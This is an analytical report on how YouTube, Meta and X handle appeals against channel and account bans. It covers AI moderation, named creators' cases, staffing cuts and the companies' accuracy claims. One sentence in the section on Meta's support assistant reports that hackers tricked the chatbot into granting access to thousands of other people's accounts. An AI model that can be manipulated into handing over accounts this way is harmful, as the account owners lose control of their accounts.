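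Creators also noticed that TeamYouTube sent its replies through Sprinklr, a customer service tool with AI features. YouTube said it used Sprinklr to route messages and suggest standard replies, and that a human agent chose or wrote each one. The headline of PiunikaWeb's *YouTube admits using AI to handle creator appeals and customer support* (2025) overstates what the company acknowledged. None of this shows who decides an appeal filed in YouTube Studio.

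On 13 November, YouTube published a list of answers about moderation and appeals. *YouTube responds to mass channel bans and moderation concerns* (Bennett, 2025) reports that YouTube staff had spent a week checking hundreds of social media posts and the channels they concerned, "outside of our typical workflows". They upheld "the vast majority" of terminations, overturned "only a handful of nuanced cases" and found no bugs. YouTube gave no exact numbers.

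This check is better evidence of whether the terminations were correct than of how YouTube handled the appeals, since a ban can be correct even if nobody read the appeal against it. YouTube could have shown how many mistakes its normal process missed by reporting how many of the overturned cases had already failed on appeal. The finding of no bugs is also hard to reconcile with the channels banned over the same Japanese channel a few days earlier, unless YouTube meant only that no fault remained.

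On the day YouTube published its answers, it terminated the animator Nani Josh's channel, which had 650,000 subscribers, for spam. Josh reported that YouTube rejected the appeal in five minutes. TeamYouTube later said that human reviewers had found the channel "correctly terminated" (Glaze, 2025, *YouTube responds to AI concerns as 12 million channels terminated in 2025*). It is unclear whether those reviewers decided the appeal or looked at the channel only after Josh complained publicly.

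In December, YouTube banned the Pokémon creator SplashPlate for circumvention, or trying to get around an earlier ban. Another channel had copied one of SplashPlate's videos, and YouTube's systems apparently mistook the original creator for the copier, according to PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight*. TeamYouTube told SplashPlate its decision was "final", then reversed it the next day after the case drew wide attention. The reversal is stronger evidence of a failed review than how quickly any appeal was rejected, because YouTube conceded that it had stood by a mistake.

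### Enderman and Chase Car

In a termination email that the creator Enderman published, YouTube said it had removed Andrew, the smaller of Enderman's two channels, because it was linked to another channel that YouTube had banned for at least three copyright strikes. YouTube warned that it would also remove the main channel unless it reinstated the linked channel, according to PiunikaWeb's *YouTube AI error terminates Enderman channel* (2025). Enderman could therefore lose both channels over one false link. The link between Andrew and the main channel was real, so a reviewer who checked only that link would have upheld the main channel's ban.

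YouTube's reversal supports Enderman's claim that the link to the Japanese channel was false. Another creator, Scrachit Gaming, reported a ban over the same channel, and TeamYouTube publicly confirmed that it had restored Scrachit Gaming's channel. The only evidence that AI alone made the decision to ban Enderman is the creator's own statement. According to SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned*, it was unclear whether a person had reviewed the channel before the ban.

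Sportskeeda's *YouTube falsely terminating creators' channels controversy* quotes the notice as giving Enderman until 4 November 2025 to appeal, one day after the farewell video, although YouTube's rules allow a year. The date may have been a mistake, but a creator who believed it could have given up a valid appeal.

The second case is Chase Car, a channel about electric vehicles. Its creator says an automated system cut off the channel's income, a human reviewer cleared the channel, and YouTube terminated it for spam months later. The creator took the case to a dispute body certified under the DSA, and the body reportedly found that the termination "was not rightful". YouTube had not acted on the ruling as of the creator's most recent update, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored*.

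The creator is the only source for this account, including the ruling. The earlier clearance would be useful evidence for whoever reviewed the appeal, but it would not prove that the ban was wrong, because the channel may have changed since then and YouTube judges eligibility for income separately from spam. Even if the creator described the ruling accurately, YouTube could lawfully decline to follow it, because the DSA does not let these bodies impose a binding settlement.

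Search Engine Journal also lists smaller channels that YouTube restored after their owners complained on X, and suggests that public complaints can be another way to appeal. This was unreliable, since in its own check of hundreds of cases, YouTube overturned only a handful.

### Bans without an offending video

When YouTube bans a channel for one severe video, a reviewer can watch that video, but a ban for spam or for a connection to another channel depends on a pattern of signals, so the reviewer may have no single item to examine.

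| Reason for the ban | What the reviewer needs | What could clear the creator |
|---|---|---|
| One severe video | The video and its context | An educational purpose, for example |
| Spam | The channel's uploads as a whole | Proof that the work is original |
| Link to a banned channel | The account data behind the link | Proof of separate ownership |

YouTube's examples of spam include mass uploads made only to gain views, automatically generated videos and other people's work with minimal edits, according to PPC Land. A single video rarely proves any of these. If a history teacher uploads 60 lessons with the same introduction and similar titles, software might mistake them for mass-produced content. Showing that one lesson was original would not answer the accusation, which concerns all 60.

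YouTube said it was working on giving creators more specific explanations and timestamps. A timestamp would help a creator find a violent scene, but not a pattern across a whole channel.

After YouTube terminates a channel, it uses both software and people to find related ones. Under YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, three copyright strikes put an account and "any associated channels" at risk of termination. It is unclear how YouTube decides that channels are associated. Shared devices, login details or payment accounts would be plausible signals, but relatives and colleagues can share these too, and strangers can use the same school computer.

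Watching every video on the teacher's channel would not show the reviewer whether the link was real. A copyright counter notification would also not help in a case like Enderman's, because the disputed videos belong to someone else.

In October 2025, YouTube wrote that when a creator appeals a termination, its team "takes another look at the content leading to the termination". This review suits a ban over a video, but when a channel is banned for its link to another channel, the creator's own content may have had nothing to do with the ban.

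### What a fast rejection can show

One creator argued that "no human can verify 45 minute video in 3 minutes", but YouTube does not require reviewers to watch the whole video. In an earlier explanation of appeals against strikes, the company said that people reviewed every appeal and were trained to find the moment that led to the restriction, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Answers Questions About Community Guidelines Appeals*.

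If YouTube rejects an appeal within three minutes, nobody can have watched the whole 45-minute video in that time, but a person could have watched the disputed part. That review could still be poor if the context is elsewhere in the video, as in the teacher's lesson.

The creator of the channel CyberCPU Tech appealed after YouTube removed two videos about ways to install Windows 11. According to the creator's account in It's FOSS's *YouTube Goes Bonkers, Removes Windows 11 Bypass Tutorials*, YouTube rejected one appeal in 45 minutes and the other in five. YouTube's stated reason for removing the first video was that it encouraged activities that risked "serious physical harm or death". Five minutes is enough time to watch a clip, but it is much harder to see how a careful reviewer could agree with that reason.

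The time needed to properly review an appeal against a spam termination depends on the channel. A reviewer could look at the titles, thumbnails and upload times of 900 nearly identical clips and reject the appeal in two minutes. Checking whether an animator's videos are original would take much longer, because the reviewer would have to compare them with other people's work and perhaps ask for project files. A rejection within five minutes is more suspicious in the animator's case, but it still doesn't show whether a person or software made the decision.

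The speed of an appeal decision is least useful for judging how carefully the case was reviewed when YouTube terminated the channel for an alleged link to another terminated channel. A human reviewer with access to login records might disprove the link in a minute, while one who sees only the words "linked to a terminated channel" could uphold the ban in ten seconds without reconsidering the evidence.

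Some instant rejections may also have been replies to second appeals. YouTube said in its November statement that it allows only one appeal per termination, a limit its help page leaves out. Anyone who appeals again gets an automated email saying that YouTube has already rejected the appeal. The wording of that email should distinguish these cases from rejected first appeals. Standard wording does not prove that a decision was automated, since YouTube also uses templates to announce decisions made by people.

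One appeal was rejected within minutes, while another had been pending for more than five weeks. A single queue in order of arrival could not normally produce both waits, so YouTube probably sorts appeals somehow, perhaps by language, type of violation or a model's estimate of their merit. If it uses such an estimate, software could largely determine the outcome even if a person confirms it.

Some creators seem to infer that an appeal decision was automated from almost any response time. PiunikaWeb reported one creator's claim that YouTube had rejected appeals in under a minute. If many first appeals ended that quickly, human review would be hard to believe. But the Change.org petition *Reinstate The Parent Tap* (2026) also blames an automated verdict for a rejection that took about four hours, which is ample time for a person to review a small channel. The petition makes a better point when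 it says that YouTube banned the channel for circumvention but left three others on the same account online, which is odd because such a ban is supposed to cover all of a person's channels.

### What YouTube's records could settle

YouTube promises on its help page that a person will review each appeal against a content decision, and TeamYouTube said the same about appeals against channel terminations. By the end of 2025, YouTube was saying that people were involved in reviewing appeals, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*. If that paraphrase is accurate, the later claim is weaker, because it would be true even if software rejected many appeals and people reviewed only the rest.

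YouTube could test the stronger claim with its own records. For each rejected appeal, they would need to show:

- when the creator filed the appeal, when a reviewer opened it and when the reviewer decided it
- which videos, account data and statements the reviewer opened
- whether the reviewer saw the software's conclusion first
- whether the system could send a rejection without a reviewer.

If YouTube rejected even one first appeal without assigning a reviewer, the claim that people review every first appeal would be false. To support the claim in link cases, the records would also have to show that the reviewer examined the data behind the link, not just a label.

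Less detailed figures from YouTube would also help, such as separate decision times for spam, links and single videos. If rejections arrived equally fast at every hour and in every language, software would be the most likely explanation, because human teams work in shifts and differ in size.

Google's *Transparency Report* says an appeal "goes to human review", but its appeal figures cover removed videos, not terminated channels. When YouTube defended its moderation in late 2025, it did not say how many terminations it had reversed.

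YouTube probably has enough staff to review termination appeals properly. It terminated more than 12 million channels between January and September 2025, or about 44,000 a day. TeamYouTube pointed out that one scam account can hold hundreds of channels, so the number of people affected was much smaller. If creators appealed 5% of the terminations and each review took 15 minutes, YouTube would need about 92 reviewers at work each day. If they appealed half, it would need about 917. The true appeal rate is unknown, but at 5%, a lack of staff would be a poor excuse for automatic rejections.

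The YouTuber MoistCr1TiKaL wants software only to flag channels, and a person to decide on each ban before it takes effect. If each of the 44,000 daily terminations took five minutes to review, YouTube would need about 610 reviewers. Reviewing bans beforehand would protect innocent creators better than an appeal, but scam channels would stay online while they waited for review.

### A new channel after a year

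In October 2025, YouTube began a pilot programme that lets some banned creators request a new channel. YouTube acknowledged that lifetime bans could be hard on creators, and that it upheld most of the terminations that creators appealed.

Creators become eligible one year after the termination, just as the right to appeal expires. YouTube describes the programme as a gradual pilot, and some creators who meet the initial criteria may not yet see the option to apply. When assessing a request, YouTube considers how severe or persistent the violations were and whether the creator's conduct on or off the platform could harm its community.

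A successful appeal restores the old channel, while a successful request for a new channel gives the creator one with no subscribers. Creators who kept copies of their old videos may re-upload any that comply with the current rules. A creator can apply to earn money from the new channel once it qualifies.

The programme excludes creators banned for copyright infringement. YouTube does not say whether this exclusion covers people banned because they were linked to someone else's copyright strikes. If it does, a creator in Enderman's position who lost the appeal could not use the programme to start again.

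YouTube decides appeals under its current rules, not those in force at the time of the ban. An appeal can therefore succeed because YouTube has since dropped a rule, even if the original decision was correct. YouTube can rule on a request for a new channel without deciding whether the ban was a mistake.

### The cleanup test of October 2026

In October 2026, YouTube began testing an alternative to immediate termination for some channels that break its spam rules. *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that an eligible channel is locked for 30 days, during which its owner cannot upload videos or post comments. The owner can appeal, delete every video on the channel, or edit or delete the offending videos and ask YouTube to review the changes.

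Deleting everything unlocks the channel immediately. The owner keeps the channel's subscribers, handle and place in the YouTube Partner Program (Oberoi, 2026, *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*). If YouTube rejects a partial cleanup, the owner can still delete everything before the 30 days are up. YouTube terminates the channel if the owner does not fix the problem in time.

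This is a large improvement for a creator who broke the rules and wants to keep the channel, but it puts an innocent creator in a difficult position. If the teacher appeals and loses, the channel may disappear, while deleting 60 legitimate lessons would save it at once. The teacher might reasonably delete them even with a good case, especially after hearing that YouTube rejects appeals within minutes. It is unclear whether an appeal pauses the 30-day deadline. If it does not, a creator whose appeal takes five weeks would have to decide whether to delete the videos before learning the result.

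## Appeals against account bans at Meta

In March 2026, as Meta began to hand more of its moderation to AI, it said people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Since then, users who have lost Facebook and Instagram accounts have described rejections within minutes and support only from chatbots. A human decision could help some of these users more than others, partly because what the reviewer has to check depends on why Meta banned the account.

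### Strikes and single violations

Meta can permanently ban an account in two ways. The Oversight Board describes both in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its full decision in the case of the Instagram user who threatened a journalist.

When Meta removes a post for breaking its rules, it may also give the account a strike that expires after a year. It counts standard and severe strikes separately and disables an account that reaches the threshold for either. For most violations, Meta adds no strike if the post is more than 90 days old, but for more severe ones the limit is four years.

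Under the other route, which the Board calls "one and done", a single violation is enough for a ban. Examples include child sexual exploitation, threats that create a genuine risk of physical harm, and illicit activity involving high-risk drugs. Meta assesses these cases individually, using factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", and can count earlier strikes against the user.

| | Accumulated strikes | Single grave violation |
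|---|---|---|
| Warning before the ban | Notices and restrictions | None needed |
| Earlier chances to appeal | After each removal | None |
| What a successful appeal must show | Enough strikes were wrong to bring the account below the threshold | The one finding was wrong |

Facebook can stop a user from posting for up to 30 days, but Meta told the Board that its only temporary penalty on Instagram is to stop an account from broadcasting live. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so a user with fewer could go from removed posts to a permanent ban without noticing any penalty in between.

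Meta also contradicts itself about strikes. It states on one page that five strikes may lead to a 30-day block on creating content, and on another that ten may. AARP, an American organisation for older people, gave its readers the lower figure. Meta does not publish the number of strikes that leads to a ban, so users can't tell how close they are to one.

A ban on one account can also lead to bans on a user's other accounts. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Bans Instagram User for Posting Video of her Dogs* (2025), Rochelle Marinato, an Australian, lost her personal Instagram account over a video of three dogs, and then her business account because it was linked to the first. As with linked channels on YouTube, a user may have to win the appeal for the first account to recover the second.

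### From notice to decision

Banned users see a message when they try to log in, and Meta tells them whether they can request another review, according to AARP. They have a limited time to request one.

Some users get stuck while trying to appeal. The Oversight Board (2026) published a comment from a researcher whose participants had pressed appeal buttons that did not work or led to a blank page. Meta asked other participants to prove their identity and then rejected their documents.

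Suppose the history teacher's account reaches a hypothetical ban threshold of ten strikes, four of them for lessons that Meta wrongly removed. A reviewer who only counts the strikes would uphold the ban, even though reopening just one of those four removals could bring the total down to nine and restore the account. An appeal against the ban can therefore correct the strikes only if the reviewer re-examines the removals that led to them.

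A ban for a single violation needs a different kind of review from a ban for repeated violations. If software mistakes a teacher's photograph of a school swimming gala for child exploitation, the appeal depends entirely on that photograph, and a human reviewer could probably see the mistake in seconds. But the teacher cannot explain the photograph without knowing that it led to the ban.

When users report an account, Meta's reviewers look at its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. Meta has not said whether reviewers see the same information in an appeal. If they do, they could easily miss an old post that caused the ban, or login records that show a hacker was in control.

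AARP quotes Meta as saying that it "can't restore accounts that were disabled for severe violations". This presumably doesn't cover accounts disabled by mistake, because Meta has restored several of those after admitting that the accusation of a severe violation was false.

### Bans for alleged child exploitation

From about May 2025, Instagram and Facebook users in several countries reported being banned for child sexual exploitation over ordinary posts. The Daily Wire's *This Mom's Last Post Was a Family Walk* links the bans to new AI moderation models that Meta had reportedly just introduced. One mother told the outlet that Instagram never said which post had prompted the ban and rejected her appeal in six minutes.

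The best-documented mistakes are the ones Meta later admitted. In June 2025, Meta permanently disabled the business account of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, after she posted a video with her daughter. Archer appealed within minutes and lost. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) reports that Meta restored the account and apologised only after ABC News in Australia contacted the company.

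Marinato's case is harder to explain as a difficult judgment. Meta had classed the video, which showed three dogs looking out of a window, as child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. Sky News Australia reported that Meta's AI assessed and rejected the appeal. If a person reviewed the appeal, they probably never opened the video. Meta's email then cited "account integrity", its general policy on harmful accounts, so Marinato had no specific accusation to answer.

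Other users had lost control of their accounts. Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. According to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, Meta deleted Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. In an appeal over a hacked account, the login history would matter more than the post.

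Meta admitted in June 2025 that a technical error had affected some Facebook Groups, but it denied any wider problem, according to TechRound. Slashdot reports that Meta also denied that wrongful suspensions had increased. In South Korea, the communications regulator asked Meta for a written explanation, and its Korean branch apologised for users' "frustration".

The number of people affected is unclear. A petition against bans "with no human customer support" had about 25,500 signatures in July 2025, and more than 60,000 users had signed a petition on the subject a year later. People can sign without having lost an account, and many who lost one never signed.

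Even a very accurate system could wrongly ban thousands of people at Meta's scale. In 2025, Meta announced that it had removed 600,000 accounts linked to predatory behaviour. If 99% of those decisions were correct, 6,000 accounts would have belonged to innocent people. The owner of a children's gym in California told the broadcaster ABC7 that Meta had wrongly taken down the business's pages and a personal account. ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* describes a photographer, Michael Calabro, who had been appealing without success since October 2025.

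A low threshold is harder to defend for a permanent ban than for removing suspected child abuse material. Meta could remove the post immediately and suspend the account until a person had reviewed it, which would protect children almost as well without deleting an innocent owner's account. Another automated check would protect innocent owners much less, because software that had matched an innocent image to one of Meta's databases of banned media would probably match it again.

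### The promise and the staff cuts

In two March 2026 statements about its plans for AI, Meta used different wording for people's role in appeals against account bans. On its transparency site, it listed "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks of its expert teams. In its news announcement, Meta (2026) wrote only that people would "continue to play a key role" in such appeals.

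People could play a key role in appeals even if software rejected most of them. But if people make the final decision, a person has to decide each appeal, even when software recommends the result.

In the same announcement, Meta said it would rely less on outside companies for moderation over the next few years and strengthen its own workforce. According to later reports, the change has been faster and less orderly than announced.

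*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a June Financial Times report that AI already handled half of Meta's content review and that the company aimed to reach 90% by the end of 2026. The headline refers to staff, but automating 90% of the work need not mean replacing 90% of the staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that the target applies to "specific content formats". Neither article specifies whether review includes appeals. If people still decided every appeal against a ban, Meta could reach its target and keep its promise, provided those appeals fitted within the 10% of review not handled by AI.

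The staff cuts make this less likely. Months after the March announcement, Meta laid off thousands of people, including some who judged accounts and handled appeals, according to Constantin. eDiscovery Today's *Meta's Automated AI Moderation Systems Are the Latest to Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Meta laid off 8,000 people, including almost the entire team that did this work, and later had to reassign hundreds of employees to moderation to restore accounts by hand. These details are less well supported than the layoffs themselves because they come from a trade blog relaying another publication.

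According to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*, Reuters reported in August that Meta's leadership had decided on deeper cuts, which would have shrunk teams by 60%, before Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed his mind.

In November, employees told The Guardian that some moderation teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to employees, the AI systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and affected users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee said that even knowing someone at Meta no longer helped much. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional. The employees' accounts suggest that the people who decide appeals against bans have less time for each one, but they don't show that software decides these appeals.

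### Camille Hanson and Jasmine Ault

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta notified Hanson that it had flagged the accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. *Instagram*, a report on the case by the technology site Notebookcheck, adds that Meta never identified the post that broke the rule.

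Hanson appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal a week later. Meta wrote that it would permanently delete all the information and added, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

A person could easily review an account in a week, so the delay is not evidence that software decided the appeal. The lack of an explanation is a more serious problem, because Hanson could not know what evidence to provide. A business accused of fraud might need to show what it sold, what it promised or whether customers received it. Meta's March 19 promise may not have covered this appeal, which Meta may have rejected earlier that month.

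The EU's ban on deciding appeals by software alone applied in any case, because Hanson's business was in Portugal. Hanson could also have taken the dispute to a certified outside body, and Meta would have paid the costs apart from a small fee. A user who is told only that no further review is possible could easily think this option doesn't exist.

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault, who works in marketing in Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile, an Instagram account from 2011, and an Instagram account for her dog. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that she received no warning and had been able to reach only AI chatbots.

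According to SmarterArticles, CBC News reported that within minutes of filing her appeal, Ault learned that Meta had closed the case and would not accept another. Meta said only that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". Ault suspects a hacker because she found suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban and a link in Meta's records between her phone number and someone in India. Meta has not publicly confirmed or denied this, and the cause of the ban remains unknown.

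| | Hanson | Ault |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the ban | March 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| Rule cited | Fraud and deception | None for the Facebook account |
| Time to rejection | A week | Minutes |
| Second appeal | Refused | Refused |
| Covered by the EU's rules on appeals | Yes | No |

Ault's case is a better test because the ban came six months after Meta made the promise. If a person made the final decision, they did so within minutes. That would be enough time to confirm an obvious violation, but hardly enough to investigate a possible account takeover, which would require comparing logins, devices and recent account changes. Meta may also have closed the case as ineligible without treating it as an appeal. It could then say that people decide every appeal even though some banned users never get an appeal.

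Meta should have much of the evidence needed to check Ault's theory. Its March announcement described an AI system that stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, which looked harmless individually but suspicious together. The same records could help a reviewer clear someone whose account a hacker had used to break the rules. It is more useful to know whether reviewers get these records than whether a person made the final decision.

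### The support assistant

The chatbots Ault encountered probably did not reject the appeal. Meta launched its AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. It can answer questions, reset passwords, explain why Meta removed a post, show the options for appeal and track what happens next. Meta says the assistant typically responds in under five seconds, but does not describe it as able to decide appeals.

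A user who can reach only a chatbot doesn't know whether a person reviewed the appeal. Even a human support agent may have no access to the appeal and no power to change the result.

Meta built the assistant into its apps and help pages, where it can be hard to use for someone who can't log in. Meta has started to offer help with logging in, beginning with some cases in the United States and Canada. Ault paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription for which Meta promises better support, but reached another chatbot. The chatbot closed her request and said she had reached her "limit of support interactions".

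LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* describes the same problem in Brazil. Meta suspended the Instagram account of the journalist Emília Bizzotto twice after hackers had allegedly used it to distribute illegal content. Bizzotto could not find a person to explain this to. Meta restored the account in July, after a long court case and questions from the publication.

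Letting the assistant restore accounts would be quicker but dangerous. In 2026, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them access to other people's accounts. Hutchinson puts the number at about 20,000 and Constantin at 34,000. Scammers would attack a chatbot that could lift bans in a similar way, by claiming to be wrongly banned owners. It would be safer for the assistant to collect the user's explanation and documents, attach them to the appeal and pass the case to a reviewer who can check them against Meta's records.

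### What Meta's accuracy figures leave out

Meta's main answer to the criticism is that its new AI systems make fewer mistakes than people. A spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told The New York Times in July that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised with the company.

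In November, Meta gave The Guardian a fuller statement. It said the figures were averages from its latest tests and concerned "enforcing against violating content", and added that people could appeal decisions they thought were wrong. This wording strongly suggests that the tests measured first decisions on posts, not appeals or account bans.

Meta also did not say what it counted as a mistake. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 100,000 posts, miss 50,000 violations and wrongly remove 10,000 innocent posts. An AI system that finds 10% more violations in the same posts would correctly remove 110,000 and miss 40,000. The number of innocent posts it would remove depends on what "13% fewer mistakes" means.

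| Meaning of "mistakes" | Innocent posts removed by people | Innocent posts removed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrongful removals | 10,000 | 8,700 |
| Wrongful removals as a share of all removals | 10,000 | About 9,400 |
| Wrongful removals plus missed violations | 10,000 | 12,200 |

The 13% drop in mistakes that Meta reported probably refers to wrongful removals, since Meta gave the increase in violations found separately. That would be a modest improvement, because the AI would at best remove 87 innocent posts for every 100 that people would have removed. The total number of wrongful removals could still rise if the AI makes more decisions than people could. If mistakes also include missed violations, the AI could make 13% fewer mistakes and still remove more innocent posts than people did.

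The improvement may vary widely between rules. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, Meta reported that the AI made over 60% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. If the later tests are comparable, the average improvement across rules means that it must be much smaller for some other rules, and the AI could be worse than people at a few of them. Meta did not give separate results for child exploitation or fraud, the accusations in the Rodney and Hanson cases. It also did not say how often human reviewers were wrong, or whether it compared the AI with its specialists or with ordinary reviewers under time pressure.

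Meta's point about the five accounts explains the bans but not why appeals such as Hanson's failed. If the older tools made the mistakes, whoever or whatever decided any appeals had a chance to correct them. Meta restored at least some of the accounts after the newspaper contacted it, so it could evidently find the mistakes when it looked. According to eDiscovery Today, Meta told several Instagram users that their accounts did follow its rules on fraud and deception.

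The defence also does not help current users, because Meta's older tools can still ban innocent people until Meta replaces those tools with a better system.

Meta's broader error figures don't show how often it wrongly bans accounts. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. In January 2025, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. The two figures could both be accurate for the same quarter. If a platform removes 0.5% of all content and 10% of those removals are wrong, the wrongful removals are 0.05% of all content. Meta also disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled its wrongful enforcement in late 2025, an increase that a quarterly average would largely hide.

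To show how well it handles ban appeals, Meta would need to have experts examine a random sample of rejected appeals and publish how many should have succeeded. It could do this separately for decisions that software prepared and those that people made unaided.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

Meta referred the case that led to the Oversight Board's June 2026 decision. It did so because the case raised a conflict between safety, free expression and dignity, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board's rules do not let it accept appeals from banned users, although many write to its members.

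Two of the posts showed a bullseye over the journalist's face. She got Meta to act only by complaining to employees she knew. After they first requested an internal review, Meta removed a different post, which insulted her. It identified the threats only after a second request. Specialist review can also miss a serious violation if nobody looks at the right posts.

The account was just short of the strike threshold, so Meta banned it for the threats. Meta had restricted the account ten times in the preceding year, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction only blocked live broadcasts, but the user's violations were in ordinary posts. The Board suggested that temporarily making an account read-only would be more likely to change a user's behavior.

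The Board agreed with the ban but stressed that it was not endorsing Meta's general approach. The more than 750 public comments that met its submission terms came largely from users who did not understand or accept their own bans. Many denied accusations of child exploitation, and some had lost accounts to strangers. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals almost immediately. On the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one commenter complained that the appeal form had no space for a written response. Some users had created new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, but Meta banned those too because banned users may not open new accounts.

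These comments can't show how common such problems are, and the Board called the reports of instant rejections anecdotal. The Board also had no appeal from the account holder to review, so the case gave it little opportunity to examine how Meta decides appeals.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta. On appeals, it said users should be able to give written reasons and still see the platform's explanation after losing their account. It suggested labels such as "it's satire" to help users show which exception applies. A label for educational material would help the history teacher, though the reviewer would still have to check that the label was accurate.

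The Board also wrote that an appeal is not effective if it puts a decision through "the same automated process, expecting different results with the same inputs". It accepted that AI could improve reviews and asked platforms to prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially bans for a single violation. Meta had promised more in March, when it said that people would make the final decision on appeals against bans, without limiting this to difficult cases. A platform could follow the Board's principle and still let software reject appeals that it classified as clear. Those could include appeals against mistaken bans like Marinato's, if the software had classified the dogs as child exploitation with high confidence.

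The Board also wants platforms to publish separate figures for bans based on strikes and bans for a single violation, with the rule behind each single-violation ban and breakdowns by region and language. Outsiders could then see a sudden rise in child exploitation bans in one country, which they now mostly learn about from petitions and news reports.

Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban and said it would review the guidance before giving an initial response, according to AndroGuider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026). Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) reports that Meta promised to respond in two months. Meta's first statement did not commit the company to any of the principles. After the European Commission's finding against its appeal process, Meta has since agreed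 to add a text box and file uploads that will let users give written reasons, but it is required to offer them only in the EU.

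## Appeals at Twitter and X after the 2022 acquisition

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. Under Musk, the company cut its moderation and safety staff, well before Meta cut its own moderation staff. It also restored thousands of banned accounts and began to limit the reach of many posts instead of suspending the people who wrote them.

Suspended users could appeal through an online form before the acquisition, although in August 2022 some could not use it because their accounts were locked. It is hard to say how well those appeals worked, because X's reports under the DSA begin in late 2023, a year after the acquisition.

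### New criteria for old suspensions

In January 2023, Twitter announced that from 1 February users could appeal suspensions and have them judged under new criteria, according to Euronews' *Twitter says users will be able to appeal account suspension* (2023). The company would suspend accounts only for severe or ongoing, repeated violations. Severe violations included illegal activity, threats of violence and targeted harassment, according to GDN Online, which carried the same Reuters report. For lesser violations, Twitter would limit a tweet's reach or ask the user to delete the tweet before using the account again.

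As at YouTube, a user could now win an appeal because the rules had changed. Someone suspended in 2021 for a few insulting tweets could admit to all of them and still get the account back. The change was much less helpful to a user Twitter had wrongly accused of threatening violence. Threats were still grounds for suspension, so that user had to persuade a reviewer that the accusation was false.

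Twitter also restored accounts without waiting for an appeal. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, criticised the company for reinstating thousands of banned users, some of whom it had banned for online hate, according to B&T's *eSafety Commissioner Slams Twitter/X For Creating “Perfect Storm” For Online Hate*. In December 2022, Musk suspended several journalists in a dispute over publishing public data about his plane, then reinstated them, according to Arab News' *Twitter says users will be able to appeal account suspension* (2023).

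Restoring accounts by policy helps the users who get them back, but it does nothing for the next person whom the software bans by mistake, and it doesn't show the company which of the old bans were wrong. It also makes the figures on appeals harder to interpret. X reports how many decisions were overturned after a complaint, which presumably excludes accounts restored in bulk but could still include old suspensions that a reviewer lifted only because the rules had changed.

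### Moderators and response times

Inman Grant's office asked X about its staffing and response times. According to X's answers, it had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful tweets since the acquisition. Inman Grant said that the cuts in safety staff "coincided with" the slower responses. Having fewer staff would be expected to slow responses, but so would an increase in reports, to which some of the restored users may have contributed. The figure also covers only reports from users who wanted a tweet removed, so appeals may have slowed by more or less than that.

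The DSA reports give a longer series for moderators. The first three rows come from X's reports and the last from the Danish study discussed earlier.

| X's report | Moderators | German speakers | French speakers | Dutch speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 2,294 | 81 | 52 | 1 |
| April 2024, as revised in May | 1,726 | 59 | 52 | 0 |
| October 2024 | 1,275 | 69 | 67 | None listed |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,059 | 43 | 55 | 0 |

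The total fell by 44% in the first year of reporting and by 54% over the whole period. The 2023 figures come from DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023), which describes a global team. The language columns are less reliable than the total because the October 2024 report counts each moderator only under their primary language and lists another 71 German speakers separately.

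On 8 May 2024, the European Commission asked X for internal documents about its moderation staff. The Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024) put the staff cut between the first two reports at almost 20%, but the figures in the table give 25%. X revised its staff numbers on 31 May, so the report presumably gave a higher number when the Commission read it.

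X also hired new moderators or moved existing staff into new roles as the team shrank. In October 2024, about a third of its moderators had been in their current role for less than a year. (The breakdown by experience adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the total in the same report.) New reviewers may take longer on each case and make more mistakes, but X publishes no data showing whether these did.

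X's moderators handle both reports and appeals from all over the world. The fall in their number therefore means that X had fewer people available for appeals from the EU, but it doesn't show how many X assigned to that work.

### Two sets of appeal figures

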